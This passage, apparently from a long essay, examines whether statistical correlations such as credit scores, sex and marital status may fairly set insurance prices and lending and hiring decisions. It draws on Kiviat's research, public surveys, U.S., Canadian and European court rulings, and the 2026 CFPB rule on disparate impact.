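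None of this shows that carefulness explains the link between scores and claims, since money troubles could lead to real accidents as well as to extra claims. The Federal Trade Commission mentions that worry about debt may distract drivers, and that people with low scores may drive further or share a car among more drivers. It tested another possibility, that people short of money neglect their brakes and tyres. If so, scores should matter less for new cars, which have not had time to wear out. The lowest-scoring customers cost 1.81 times as much as the highest-scoring among the oldest cars, 1.68 times as much among the newest, and 1.64 times as much among those in between. Poor maintenance can account for only a small part of the link.

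Insurers should now be able to get better evidence, because many use devices that record how far a car travels and how sharply the driver brakes. An insurer that also has credit scores could check whether the scores still predict claims among people who drive equally far in the same manner. If they don't, scores predict claims because they indicate how people drive. If they do, the explanation must involve something the devices don't record, such as where people park or how readily they claim.

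### What lawmakers wanted to know

Insurers thought they should not have to explain the correlation. An Allstate lawyer told Congress in 2003 that the company relied on the scores' predictive power, not on an explanation for it. Kiviat's *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019) examines why this argument did not satisfy lawmakers, even though most of them accepted actuarial fairness in principle. She analysed more than 6,600 pages of documents and 28 hours of recordings dating back to the early 1990s, including state and congressional hearings and the minutes of regulators' meetings.

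By the late 1990s, most regulators agreed that credit scores predicted losses. They then asked why, and some insurers took the question as a demand for proof of causation, as they later took the NAIC's guide. In Kiviat's reading, lawmakers wanted a plausible story that would let them judge whether the people paying more deserved to, and few wanted proof of causation.

The same lawmaker could therefore find the scores fair or unfair depending on how the correlation was explained. A higher price seemed acceptable if irresponsible people both missed payments and drove badly, but not if low earners claimed for damage that richer people could pay for themselves. Both accounts are causal, and either would satisfy a rule that required only a rational explanation. Kiviat concludes that people used causal theories as "a tool of moral adjudication". Causation mattered to them chiefly as evidence about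 who was at fault.

Lawmakers also asked why people had low scores. Sometimes the cause was something a lender had done. A lender that failed to report how much a customer owed could lower that customer's score, which led Georgia's insurance commissioner to ask in 2001 how an unknown debt could be "a strike against them". During the financial crisis, banks cut their customers' credit limits. Someone who owed $2,000 on a card with a $10,000 limit was using 20 per cent of the limit. If the bank cut the limit to $4,000, the same debt used 50 per cent, and the score could fall. Fair Isaac, the company behind the first modern credit-based insurance scores, replied that cardholders could still control their balances.

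In other cases, the customer had made a choice that lawmakers admired. A Michigan legislator complained in 2002 that his grandparents, who paid cash for everything, would pay more for insurance because they had no borrowing record. Scores also fell when people applied to several lenders to find the cheapest mortgage. Lawmakers thought comparing lenders was sensible, and many states told insurers to count a cluster of mortgage enquiries as one.

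A model law by the National Council of Insurance Legislators, an association of state lawmakers, eventually listed "extraordinary life circumstances" for which insurers should make exceptions. By 2009 these included:

- a serious illness or injury, of the customer or a close relative
- the death of a spouse, child or parent
- divorce
- identity theft
- involuntary unemployment for three months or more
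- military deployment overseas

People choose to divorce or to join the army, though not to be bereaved, so the list cannot rest on control alone. Lawmakers excused some choices because they considered them respectable. Kiviat remarks that not long ago many people would have counted divorce as a moral failing.

Whether these exemptions make prices more or less accurate depends on whether credit scores predict claims because they reflect carefulness or because money trouble itself causes claims, which nobody has established. Suppose that 100 customers with low scores cost the insurer an average of $900 each, and that 20 of them recently lost their jobs. If scores reflect carefulness, the 20 may be careful people whose scores misrepresent them. They might cost $500 each, while the other 80 cost $1,000 each. Charging the 20 only $500 each then corrects an overcharge. If money trouble itself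 causes claims, the 20 may cost $900 each, like the others. Charging them $500 each then leaves the insurer $8,000 short, which other customers have to cover.

An insurer could use this difference to test the explanations by comparing the claims of customers who received an exemption with those of other customers with equally low scores. The comparison would be imperfect, because people who apply for an exemption may be more organised than those who don't, but it would be far more informative than another hearing about which explanation is more plausible.

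Kiviat acknowledges that people at a public hearing are trying to persuade an audience, so their words may not reveal their motives. A legislator who wanted to please constituents with high premiums might also have talked about blameless widows. Still, the laws that followed match the arguments closely, down to the treatment of mortgage enquiries.

The exemptions protected only people whom lawmakers considered blameless. The Society Pages, a sociology site, asks who will be protected from algorithms if people think algorithms are unfair only to those who are "good". Lawmakers excused customers whose low scores were due to bad luck, but they rarely suggested that customers whose high scores were due to good luck, such as having wealthy parents, should lose their discounts.

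### State laws and the Georgia proposal

The first version of the model law, from 2002, was mostly about procedure. According to the Federal Trade Commission, its main rules bar insurers from raising a price or refusing a policy solely because of credit information, and require them to tell customers when they use it and to recalculate the price if the credit report turns out to be wrong. The Louisiana Department of Insurance's *Report on insurers' practice of credit scoring* names 28 states, including Georgia and Texas, that adopted the model in some form.

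By 2019, according to Kiviat, every state restricted credit scoring in car or home insurance, but only four banned it outright. Just two bans had passed after a long legislative debate: Massachusetts's for car insurance and Maryland's for home insurance. New Jersey once had an effective ban on scoring in car insurance but had abandoned it by 2007.

In Texas, Montemayor concluded that he could not ban the scores because state law allowed classifications that the data supported, and he left the decision to the legislature. He wrote in his letter that credit scoring lacked the obvious causal link that a driving record has, and so had come to look like a surrogate for "something sinister". He thought no formula could reconcile the economics with the public's sense of fairness, and called the choice "a matter of guessing the right answer for the times".

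Georgia may be the next state to reconsider. Keisha Waites, who won the November 2026 election for insurance commissioner, wants the state legislature to ban the use of credit scores and ZIP codes. She said that they "have nothing to do with calculating your risk". The evidence is against her if she meant that credit scores do not predict claims. She may instead have meant that poor credit does not make people crash, which may be true, though nobody has shown it. Ricardo Lara's remark about marital status in California is ambiguous in the same way.

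Marc Hyden attacked the plan in the R Street Institute's *Incoming insurance commissioner endorses premium-raising reforms* (2026). He argues that a ban would raise premiums for most Georgians, and quotes an insurance agency's warning that some companies' premiums could rise by as much as 60 per cent without scores. The federal figures support the claim about most Georgians better than the 60 per cent figure. If scoring lowered predicted costs for 59 per cent of customers, a ban would probably raise prices for a majority. But undoing the median reduction of 13 per cent would mean an increase of about 15 per cent, although some customers would face much larger increases and others would pay less.

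Hyden also observes that the states he lists as having bans, California, Hawaii, Massachusetts and Michigan, are not known for healthy insurance markets. The Federal Trade Commission compared a related measure across states with and without credit scoring, the share of drivers who had to buy cover through state-run programmes because no private insurer would take them. The share was higher in states without scoring, but it had been higher before insurers introduced the scores, and it changed in nearly the same way in both groups from 1996 to 2003. The bans therefore probably did not cause the difference. The figures also do not support the insurers' claim that scoring makes cover easier to obtain.

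### What people say is fair

To find out what people other than lawmakers think, Kiviat (2021), in *Which Data Fairly Differentiate*, surveyed 1,095 American adults in February 2019, chosen and weighted to represent the population. Respondents read about a car insurer that planned to predict who would file claims and charge those people more or refuse to insure them, and about a lender that planned to do the same with people who would not repay on time. They rated how fair it would be for each company to use 16 types of information, on a five-point scale from very unfair to very fair. They were told that, according to the company, statistical analysis had shown each type to be predictive.

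| Information | Fair for a car insurer | Fair for a lender |
|---|---|---|
| Accident history | about 75% | not asked |
| Speeding tickets | 75% | 33% |
| How sharply a person brakes, accelerates and turns | 50% | not asked |
| Credit report or score | 36% | 68% |
| When or where a person drives | about 30% | not asked |

The percentages combine "somewhat fair" and "very fair". Everyone had been told that all the information was predictive, so prediction alone was evidently not enough for most people. They thought a speeding ticket was relevant to insurance and a credit report to lending, but were much less willing to accept speeding tickets in lending or credit reports in insurance. They rated web browsing, social media activity and grocery purchases among the least fair for both companies, alongside race and sex, even though people largely choose what they buy and read.

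Respondents also explained some of their answers in writing. Those who approved of a factor mostly said that it was related to the outcome. A few referred to the statistics, but many more reasoned from everyday experience, saying that someone who pays the cable bill will probably pay a loan, or that someone responsible with credit is likely to be a responsible driver. Lawmakers had also wanted a believable connection rather than proof of a cause. Accident history was among the most accepted factors, although a past accident does not cause the next one.

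People who disapproved of a factor complained most often that it lumped together people who differed morally. A person may move house because of an eviction or for a better job. Medical bills can ruin a credit score. One respondent pointed out that a night-shift worker and a drug dealer both drive late, and "shouldn't be judged on the same criteria".

The answers about night driving suggest that a causal link is not sufficient either. Darkness and tiredness plausibly cause crashes, so the time someone drives is a better candidate for a cause than a speeding ticket. Yet only about 30 per cent of respondents thought it fair for insurers to use the time of driving. People seem to want a believable link first, and then to ask whether using the factor would penalise someone who had a good reason for what they did or no choice about it.

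Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found a similar mixture of concerns in a different setting. In 2018 they asked 576 people whether it was fair for a computer program to use various facts about defendants, such as their criminal history or their friends' criminal records, to predict reoffending. They also asked about eight properties of each fact, including whether it caused reoffending, whether it was relevant, whether the records were reliable, whether it was private and whether the defendant had chosen it. The researchers could use a person's answers about these properties to predict whether that person would call the fact fair to use, and the predictions were right more than 85 per cent of the time. Much of the disagreement about fairness was therefore disagreement about the facts' properties, including whether they caused reoffending.

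Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, Marvin van Bekkum and colleagues surveyed 999 people in the Netherlands about modern insurance practices and reported in 2025 that respondents considered almost all of the practices unfair. People objected less when customers could influence the premium, and more when the factor seemed illogical or when poor people would pay more. The last concern can conflict with the other two, because a factor may be logical and within customers' control but still make poor people pay more.

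Such surveys measure what people find plausible, not what is true. A respondent who thinks responsible borrowers are responsible drivers may have heard the idea from an insurer. Kiviat also asked about one factor at a time, without mentioning how prices would change or which groups would pay more. Respondents could call credit scores, ZIP codes and driving times all unfair without saying what insurers should use instead, or how much extra they would pay to have those factors dropped.

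Poll results can also depend on who commissions the poll. A representative of PCI, an insurers' trade group, told PropertyCasualty360 (*Key Texas Credit Scoring Study Due*, 2005) that the group had helped defeat a ban in Colorado by showing legislators polls in which most of their constituents wanted credit scoring allowed. Other surveys have generally found that Americans consider the practice unfair.

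In 2006 polls suggested that Oregon's voters would approve a ban on credit scoring in insurance. According to Kiviat, the industry then spent $5 million on a campaign arguing that people with good credit should not have to subsidise people with bad credit. Opinion turned, and the ban failed. The polls and the vote may both have reflected what people honestly thought, because the campaign had changed the question from whether people with low scores deserved to pay more to whether people with high scores deserved to lose their discount.

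## How courts have treated statistical evidence about groups

Judges must give reasons for their decisions, unlike the Oregon voters who let insurers go on using credit scores. In disputes over accurate statistics about men and women, judges have applied different tests. Some asked how closely sex correlated with the relevant behaviour, and others asked whether the law protects individuals from being treated as averages. A few asked for a causal explanation. Canada's Supreme Court asked whether the insurer had any practical alternative.

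### Young men and beer in Oklahoma

Oklahoma used to let women buy weak (3.2 per cent) beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state defended this as a road safety measure, because young men were more likely to drive drunk. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law in *Craig v. Boren* (1976), by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that a law distinguishing between the sexes must serve an important objective and be substantially related to achieving it. Road safety was important enough, but the majority thought the statistics were too weak to justify the distinction.

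In Craig v. Boren (1976), the US Supreme Court focused on arrests for driving under the influence of alcohol. It said police had arrested 2 per cent of men aged 18 to 20 for this offence, compared with 0.18 per cent of women. Justice Brennan called this "an unduly tenuous 'fit'" between being male and driving drunk. He also mistakenly called the men's arrest rate a correlation of 2 per cent. The correlation depends on the difference between the two rates, and the men's rate was about 11 times the women's.

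The rates may be wrong. Police made 427 arrests of young men and 24 of young women for driving under the influence, a ratio of nearly 18 to one. They made another 966 arrests of young men and 102 of young women for drunkenness. The two offences together give 1,393 and 126 arrests, a ratio of 11 to one, so the 2 per cent rate for young men probably includes people who were drunk but not driving. On the same population figures, the rates for drunk driving alone would be about 0.6 per cent for men and 0.03 per cent for women. If so, the fit between sex and drunk driving was even looser than Brennan thought, and the relative difference between the sexes was even larger.

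Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, thought the Court should have asked only whether drunk driving was sufficiently more common among men, because the issue was whether Oklahoma could treat men and women differently. He argued that a low arrest rate would count just as much against a ban on everyone aged 18 to 20, about 1 per cent of whom were arrested. Yet the majority accepted that Oklahoma could choose any minimum age if it applied the same one to both sexes.

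Rehnquist's logic is hard to fault, but Justice John Paul Stevens had a better argument for the majority's result. The law restrained every young man in the state because about 2 per cent had probably broken a law on alcohol, and Stevens objected to "visiting the sins of the 2% on the 98%". This objection is stronger against a ban than against a higher price, because an insurer can set a surcharge in proportion to a small difference in risk, whereas Oklahoma could only allow a sale or forbid it.

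The majority also doubted that arrests measured drunk driving accurately, because police might arrest reckless young men and see young women safely home. A roadside survey in Oklahoma City partly supports this doubt. It found alcohol in the blood of 14.6 per cent of male and 11.5 per cent of female drivers under 20, a much smaller gap than in arrests. But 78 per cent of those drivers were male, so between four and five young men had been drinking for every young woman who had. The survey also counted very small amounts of alcohol, and men may have been more likely to be seriously drunk. Lenient policing may therefore explain part of the gap in arrests, but probably not most of it. Rehnquist added that if the stereotype of reckless young men was as widespread as the majority believed, some young men might be living up to it.

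The law might have been struck down even with better statistics. Brennan pointed out that studies regularly found the lowest rates of problem drinking among Jews and Italian Catholics. If statistics alone determined what a state could do, a state could sell alcohol to these two groups on easier terms than to everyone else.

### Women's longer lives and their pensions

The Los Angeles pension plan whose critics blamed men's shorter lives on smoking and stressful jobs reached the U.S. Supreme Court two years later, in *Los Angeles Dept. of Water & Power v. Manhart* (1978). The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit (1978) summarised the plan as paying men and women equal pensions but taking larger contributions from women, because it used separate mortality tables for the sexes. Women contributed 14.84 per cent more than men.

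Stevens, this time writing for the majority, accepted the undisputed fact that women live longer on average, but held that the employer could not use it. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits sex discrimination in employment, protects individuals, and many women die sooner than the average man. Stevens remarked in a footnote that men's heavier smoking might explain a significant part of the gap, but he would have ruled against the plan even if the gap had been proved entirely biological.

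Chief Justice Warren Burger dissented and used the argument about causes to defend the employer. He reasoned that many things affect how long people live and that no employer could measure them all. In his view, sex captured their combined effect and was the only objective basis for estimating the cost of a pension. He concluded that the plan distinguished between people by longevity rather than sex, which the law allowed. The majority replied that the distinction was based only on sex.

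In *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the opposite arrangement, in which men and women paid in the same amount and women received smaller pensions. Education Week (1983) reported that Nathalie Norris, an Arizona state employee, would get $320 a month for life, while a man who had invested the same amount would get $354. Ignoring interest, a man who drew his pension for 15 years would receive $63,720, and a woman would need about 16 years and seven months to receive as much. If women live that much longer on average, the two groups get equal value. But if Norris died after 15 years, she would have received $6,120 less than a man who also died after 15 years.

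The insurers' tables distinguished people of the same age only by sex. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that the tables ignored smoking, alcohol, weight, and medical and family history. A woman who smoked heavily therefore got a smaller pension than a man of the same age who had never smoked, because women on average live longer.

Norris won by five votes to four. Powell (1983), in *Justice Powell, Dissenting, Arizona Governing Comm. V. Norris*, warned that employers might have to stop offering life annuities or make disruptive changes to long-established calculation methods. O'Connor (1983), in *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris*, cast the deciding vote but joined the dissenters in limiting the remedy to pensions earned from later contributions.

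Both rulings bound only employers, so an insurer selling an annuity directly to a customer could still price by sex, even though the statistics were the same and the customer was equally an individual. The Court still reads Title VII as protecting individuals. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), all nine justices relied on this reading to reject a rule that required extra evidence from majority-group plaintiffs.

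### Young men's car insurance in Pennsylvania and Ontario

Philip Mattes, an unmarried man of 26 with a spotless driving record, paid Hartford $148 a year more for car insurance than a similar woman would have. He complained to Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, who withdrew his approval of Hartford's prices. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania upheld the commissioner's decision by five votes to two in *Hartford Acc. & Indem. v. Insurance Com'r* (1984).

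The correlation was strong. Among Pennsylvanians aged 25 to 29, there were 7.28 accidents for every 100 licensed male drivers and 2.96 for every 100 female drivers, a ratio of about 2.5. These figures do not account for how far people drove. According to evidence in *Craig*, male drivers under 20 in Oklahoma City drove 50% more miles than female drivers. If the same was true of Pennsylvanians in their late twenties, men had about 1.6 times as many accidents per mile as women. Hartford had not used the state's figures to set its prices, and its own statistics did not show whether the policyholder was driving when an accident happened.

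Chief Justice Robert Nix's majority opinion rested mainly on the wording of the state's insurance law. One clause already required price differences to reflect probable losses, so a separate ban on "unfairly discriminatory" prices had to mean something more. Pennsylvania's voters had added an Equal Rights Amendment to their constitution in 1971, and Nix held that sex discrimination had been unfair discrimination ever since.

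Nix also made a causal argument, quoting a 1978 NAIC task force report. The task force treated mileage as a causal factor but thought that causal defenses of pricing by sex relied on "questionable social stereotypes". Shapo writes that the NAIC voted down a recommendation of this kind in the 1970s, so the passage is weak evidence of what regulators as a group believed.

Justice William Hutchinson, who agreed with Nix, put more weight on causation. He wrote that charging men and women differently was plainly unfair without "at least a causal relation" between sex and accidents, and Hartford had shown only a correlation. He regarded sex as a convenient proxy for other factors that were harder to identify. But Hutchinson also joined Justice John Flaherty in saying that the commissioner would have lost without the Equal Rights Amendment. They did not think insurance law required a causal link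 for every rating factor. Hutchinson required one for sex because the constitution had already made sex a suspect reason for treating people differently.

The main dissent came from Justice James McDermott, who considered "unfairly discriminatory" a technical term for prices unrelated to risk. Since 1971 the legislature had twice prohibited sex discrimination in insurance, exempting prices both times. McDermott also pointed out that young women would pay more under the ruling. Hartford's evidence was that equal pricing would raise premiums for unmarried women aged 25 to 29 by 36 per cent and lower them for unmarried men by 19 per cent. If those percentages applied to Mattes, his premium would fall from about $366 to about $296, and a similar woman's would rise from about $218 to the same amount.

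The legislature responded by amending the law to allow car insurance prices based on sex. The Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania (1988) then struck down the change as a violation of the Equal Rights Amendment.

The Supreme Court of Canada reached the opposite result on a very similar complaint in *Zurich Insurance Co. v. Ontario* (1992). Michael Bates, a single man of 20 with a clean record, complained in 1983 that Zurich charged him more because of his age, sex and marital status. Young single men had more accidents than other drivers, and more serious ones. Ontario's Human Rights Code allowed insurers to distinguish between people by these traits on "reasonable and bona fide grounds", so the dispute was whether the statistics made Zurich's prices reasonable.

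Justice John Sopinka, writing for a five-to-two majority, saw a conflict between human rights law, which requires that people be treated on their own merits, and insurance, which depends on group averages. He did not think an accurate correlation was enough, since the Code was meant to protect people from collective fault. The insurer also had to show that it had no practical alternative. Zurich succeeded because in 1983 insurers lacked the statistics needed to replace age, sex and marital status with other factors. Sopinka said insurers should try to stop using protected traits.

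Two judges dissented, for different reasons. Justice Claire L'Heureux-Dubé thought Zurich had shown a correlation but not a causal connection between being young, male or single and having accidents. Justice Beverley McLachlin objected that Zurich had to prove that no alternative existed, and could not do so by pointing to the absence of data that the industry had failed to collect.

McLachlin identified the main weakness of the majority's test. An insurer that never records mileage can truthfully say it has no way to price by mileage. Hutchinson would have called pricing by sex a mere convenience in the same circumstances, so Pennsylvania and Canada differed partly over when an insurer is to blame for lacking an alternative.

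### An Advocate General's argument and the European Court's

At the European Court of Justice, an independent adviser called an Advocate General often proposes how to decide a case before the judges rule. The judges may adopt the proposed result without adopting the adviser's reasons, and later writers sometimes attribute words to the Court that only the adviser used.

In *Ten Oever* (1993), a Dutch pension fund for window cleaners and office cleaners had refused a widower the survivor's pension that it paid to widows. The European Court of Justice held that such pensions counted as pay and so had to be equal, but only for work done after 17 May 1990. It did not decide whether women's longer average lives could justify unequal treatment. Van Gerven (1993) discusses that question in *Opinion of Advocate General Van Gerven delivered on 28 April 1993*, which covers *Ten Oever* and three other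 pension cases. A case note in the German Law Journal, *ECJ Finally Paves the Way for Unisex Premiums and Benefits*, correctly credits the passage on the principle of insurance to Van Gerven.

Van Gerven concluded that calculations based on sex were incompatible with equal treatment, but in two of the related cases the Court let employers pay different amounts into a pension fund for men and women, reasoning that these contributions were not pay. It also remarked that employees' own contributions had to be the same for both sexes.

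A Belgian consumer organisation, Test-Achats, and two individuals challenged an exemption in a 2004 EU directive. The directive required insurers to charge men and women the same, but let member states permit different prices where sex was "a determining factor" in the risk and reliable data supported the difference. Belgium had used the exemption for life insurance. In *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*, Juliane Kokott (2010) advised the Court to strike the exemption down. She noted that the Court had never ruled on whether a purely statistical link with sex could justify different prices.

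Kokott accepted that insurers have to work with groups, but said the law determines which groups they may use. Governments had argued that women live longer and that men cause more serious road accidents, but she considered these differences only statistically linked to sex. She reasoned that lifespan depends heavily on work, family circumstances, diet, drinking, drug use and exercise, and that as traditional roles disappear, these factors can no longer be clearly linked to being a man or a woman. She concluded that insurers were using sex as a substitute for facts that were harder to record, and that convenience did not justify doing so. She would accept direct discrimination only if relevant differences between the sexes could be "established with certainty".

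This argument shows that behaviour matters, but it leaves open whether sex matters too. Kokott cited no mortality figures. Both men and women have stressful jobs, as she wrote, but it does not follow that men and women in equally stressful jobs live equally long. Sex may also affect the risk indirectly, by influencing some of the behaviour. Certainty is also a very demanding standard, which the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer would have had difficulty meeting in 1964.

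Kokott also made an argument that does not depend on causes. EU law bars insurers from pricing by race or ethnic origin, and she argued that sex, like race, is "inseparably linked" to a person and beyond that person's influence. She said age differs because everyone passes through the years that cost less and more to insure. Her example of unacceptable pricing by race was a health insurer that varied premiums with skin colour because of different risks of skin cancer. Yet skin colour is a real cause of that risk, since pigment protects skin from sunlight. The directive also prohibited insurers from charging women more for the costs of pregnancy, which are obviously linked to sex by biology. Kokott defended this rule by noting that every pregnancy also involves a man. If insurers may not use even these differences, pricing by sex must be wrong for some reason other than the lack of a proven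 cause.

The European Court of Justice struck down the exemption in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), but on narrower grounds. The directive's stated purpose was equal prices for men and women, and its preamble described different prices as exemptions from that rule. The legislators had therefore assumed that men and women were in comparable situations. An exemption with no time limit could frustrate the directive's purpose indefinitely, so it was incompatible with the equality guarantees in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Court declared it invalid from 21 December 2012.

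None of this depends on why women live longer. The judges did not adopt Kokott's requirement of certainty or her phrase "inseparably linked". On her reasoning, the EU could never authorise insurers to price by sex. The Court's reasoning leaves that possibility open, because it held the legislators to an assumption they had made themselves. We cannot tell from it how the judges would have ruled on a directive that had treated men and women as different risks from the beginning.

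### Prices after Test-Achats

Kokott expected equal pricing to raise premiums for one sex and lower them for the other. But Schanze, in *Injustice by Generalization*, cites a January 2013 article in the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung headlined "More expensive for all". It described a study which found that the sex that had previously paid more was saving very little, while some premiums for the other sex had risen dramatically. The article is poor evidence of where prices settled, because it appeared three weeks after the ruling took effect, when insurers unsure how many men and women would buy a product had a reason to price cautiously.

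Adverse selection could mean that charging men and women the same price for annuities leaves nobody better off. CENIE's *Unisex Pricing of Annuities* explains that, ignoring interest, expenses and profit, the fair price of an income of €1 a year for life equals the buyer's remaining life expectancy in years. Suppose this is 21 years for women and 18 for men, so that women used to pay €21 and men €18. With equal numbers of each, a single price would be €19.50. If half the men then decide this is too much and leave, women make up two-thirds of the buyers and the price has to rise to €20. If all the men leave, women pay €21 as before, and men can no longer buy an annuity at a price they will accept. Real annuity markets may not go this far, since many people buy through a pension scheme.

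Drivers who need a car cannot leave the market as easily, because car insurance is compulsory. The more important question there is whether insurers replaced sex with something else. In a 2015 study of British car insurance quotes, the economist Stephen McDonald found that, for young drivers, prices had risen in occupations dominated by men relative to those dominated by women. We would expect this if occupation had become a proxy for sex, although occupation may also predict accidents for other reasons. A woman in a mostly male trade could now pay more partly because her male colleagues crash more often, even though the rule was meant to protect people from being judged by their sex.

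### Four tests applied to the same driver

Mattes's surcharge is a useful case on which to compare the tests, because the figures are known and each test treats them differently.

| Test | Judge who used it | Result for Mattes's surcharge |
|---|---|---|
| Does the trait closely fit the behaviour? | Brennan, in *Craig* | Fails, because at least 92 in every 100 men had no accident |
| Does the law protect individuals from this generalisation? | Stevens, in *Manhart* | Fails, however accurate the averages are |
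| Is there a causal link? | Hutchinson, in *Hartford* | Fails unless the insurer shows that sex affects accidents |
| Is there a practical alternative? | Sopinka, in *Zurich* | Passes if insurers have no data on better factors |

Insurance in general could not meet a standard of close fit. Most drivers who crashed last year will not crash this year, so even pricing by accident record would fail. Brennan's test makes sense for a rule that forbids something outright, because each person wrongly included bears the full burden, but it gives little guidance on how large a price difference should be.

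The law can protect people from being judged by group averages only for certain traits, because every insurance price relies on such averages. A careful driver charged more for high mileage could make the same complaint as Norris. Someone must therefore decide which generalisations to forbid, and in these cases Congress, Pennsylvania's voters and the EU's legislators did. After that, more evidence about accidents or lifespans could not change the result.

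An insurer can win under a causal test, but it is unclear what it would have to prove. If Hartford had shown that men crashed more only because they drove further, sex could still be a cause, with mileage as its mediator, as in the earlier example. Hutchinson would presumably have replied that Hartford should charge for mileage. If so, he wanted more than a causal link, and the insurer also had to use the cause closest to the accident that it could reasonably measure. That would bring his test close to Sopinka's.

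The result of Sopinka's test can change even if accident rates stay the same. For example, an insurer that could not measure mileage reliably in 1983 can now do so with a device in the car. In *Ison v. Lara*, by contrast, the California court did not have to look for an alternative to marital status, because the case depended on which of the state's laws prevailed.

The European Court's objection to an exemption without a time limit suggests a way to address McLachlin's complaint. A legislature could let insurers use a protected trait for a fixed period, say five years, and require them to collect data on possible replacements during that time. Insurers that failed to look for a replacement would then lose permission to use the trait, whereas under the test in *Zurich* that failure could allow them to keep using it.

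## The same correlation in lending, hiring, sentencing and medicine

A car insurer in California may still charge unmarried drivers more than married ones, but a bank may not charge unmarried borrowers more anywhere in the United States, however well marital status predicts missed payments. Employers, criminal courts and doctors also predict outcomes from facts about people. Each group may use some correlations that the others may not, depending largely on what the prediction is for.

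### Credit scores and the reasons lenders give

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex and marital status, and added race, religion, age and other traits in 1976. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Federal Reserve wrote and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over in 2011.

Regulation B requires a credit scoring system to predict creditworthiness, but the lender doesn't have to show that the factors it uses cause people to repay or default. eCFR's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* defines a scoring system as "demonstrably and statistically sound" if the lender bases it on data comparing creditworthy with uncreditworthy applicants, develops it for a legitimate business purpose, validates it by accepted statistical methods and keeps checking that it still works. A lender could include the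 age of an applicant's car in such a score even if nobody knew why people with old cars repaid less often.

Yet the regulation bars lenders from using some correlations that have an obvious causal explanation. They may not use statistics on how likely a category of people is to have children and lose income as a result. Having a baby often does interrupt a mother's earnings, but a bank may not refuse a young woman a loan because of what other young women do. A statistically sound system may use age as a predictor, provided that age does not count against anyone 62 or over.

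Applicants who are refused a loan are entitled to know the main reasons. CFPB's official guidance, *Comment for 1002.9*, tells lenders to disclose the actual reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. Lenders need not explain how or why the factor counted, so a notice may say "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had lived at the address too briefly. American insurance regulators request a rational explanation, which must at least account for the direction of an effect. The lending rule instead aims for honesty by stopping lenders from hiding a strange reason behind a sensible one.

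This duty survived the CFPB's 2026 changes. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, lists refusal notices among the provisions left untouched.

### The 2026 rule on disparate impact

Until July 2026, Regulation B also said that a neutral lending practice could be unlawful because of its disparate impact. The old guidance, which NCLC quotes, made an exception for a practice that met "a legitimate business need", unless the lender could reasonably meet that need just as well by less harmful means.

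Suppose a lender had refused anyone whose car was more than ten years old, and this had excluded 40 per cent of Black applicants and 20 per cent of white applicants. Once the applicants had shown this gap, the lender would have had to justify the policy, perhaps by showing that owners of old cars defaulted twice as often as other borrowers. The applicants could still have won by showing that another factor, such as savings, predicted default equally well and excluded 30 per cent of Black and 25 per cent of white applicants. The lender would not have had to prove that old cars cause defaults.

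CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed this stage. The rule was published on 22 April and took effect on 21 July. It states that the Act does not provide for liability based on effects. A lender that uses a neutral factor now violates the regulation only if it designed or applied that factor as a proxy "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people by a protected trait. If a lender's model used the age of an applicant's car as a proxy for race, the lender would therefore violate this rule only if someone had intended the model to work that way.

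The CFPB based its decision mainly on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under statutes that refer to the consequences of an action. The Fair Housing Act, for example, forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. ECOA forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" certain traits and has no similar phrase. The bureau also worried that lenders might consider race to avoid lawsuits, or avoid new methods because they could not predict the effects on each group.

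Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. Critics pointed out that a 1976 Senate report told courts to follow the employment cases on disparate impact, and that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination. They added that the bureau had given no examples of lenders balancing their decisions by race, and that intent is hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision.

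The critics' best legal argument is that the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims in 2015 under the mortgage provision of the Fair Housing Act, which, like the credit statute, does not mention effects. The CFPB replied that the Court had barely explained this conclusion. The bureau can also argue that a neighboring provision of the Fair Housing Act does refer to effects, whereas no part of the credit statute does. The legal question is therefore closer than either side admits, but it has no bearing on whether lenders ought to justify harmful correlations.

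Lenders still face the old test in some cases. Mortgages remain subject to the Fair Housing Act, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, a law firm's summary, notes that New York and Illinois still allow disparate-impact claims over credit. Courts may reject the bureau's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in Washington to overturn the rule, and the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group filed a second lawsuit on 29 October, according to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

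### Job tests since Griggs

The legal test the CFPB removed came from employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a North Carolina power company required a high school diploma and passing scores on two general aptitude tests for jobs outside its lowest-paid department. In 1960, 34 per cent of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 per cent of Black men. The company had not studied whether its requirements predicted performance, and employees who had not met them were doing the same jobs satisfactorily. The Supreme Court held unanimously that such requirements must have "a manifest relationship to the employment in question". In 1991 Congress wrote a similar standard into Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination.

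The federal *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) let an employer show that relationship in more than one way. One is to show that test scores correlate with job performance. Another is to show that the test samples the job's content, as a typing test does for a typist, which makes its connection to the work clear without statistics. The first method can in principle justify a test even when no one can explain why its scores correlate with performance.

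Large data sets make the first method easier to satisfy. Under the guidelines, a correlation generally has to be statistically significant at the conventional one-in-20 level. With 100 employees, that requires a correlation coefficient of about 0.20, but with 10,000 it requires only about 0.02, which would account for 0.04 per cent of the variation in performance. Employers are also supposed to consider the size of the relationship, but the guidelines set no minimum.

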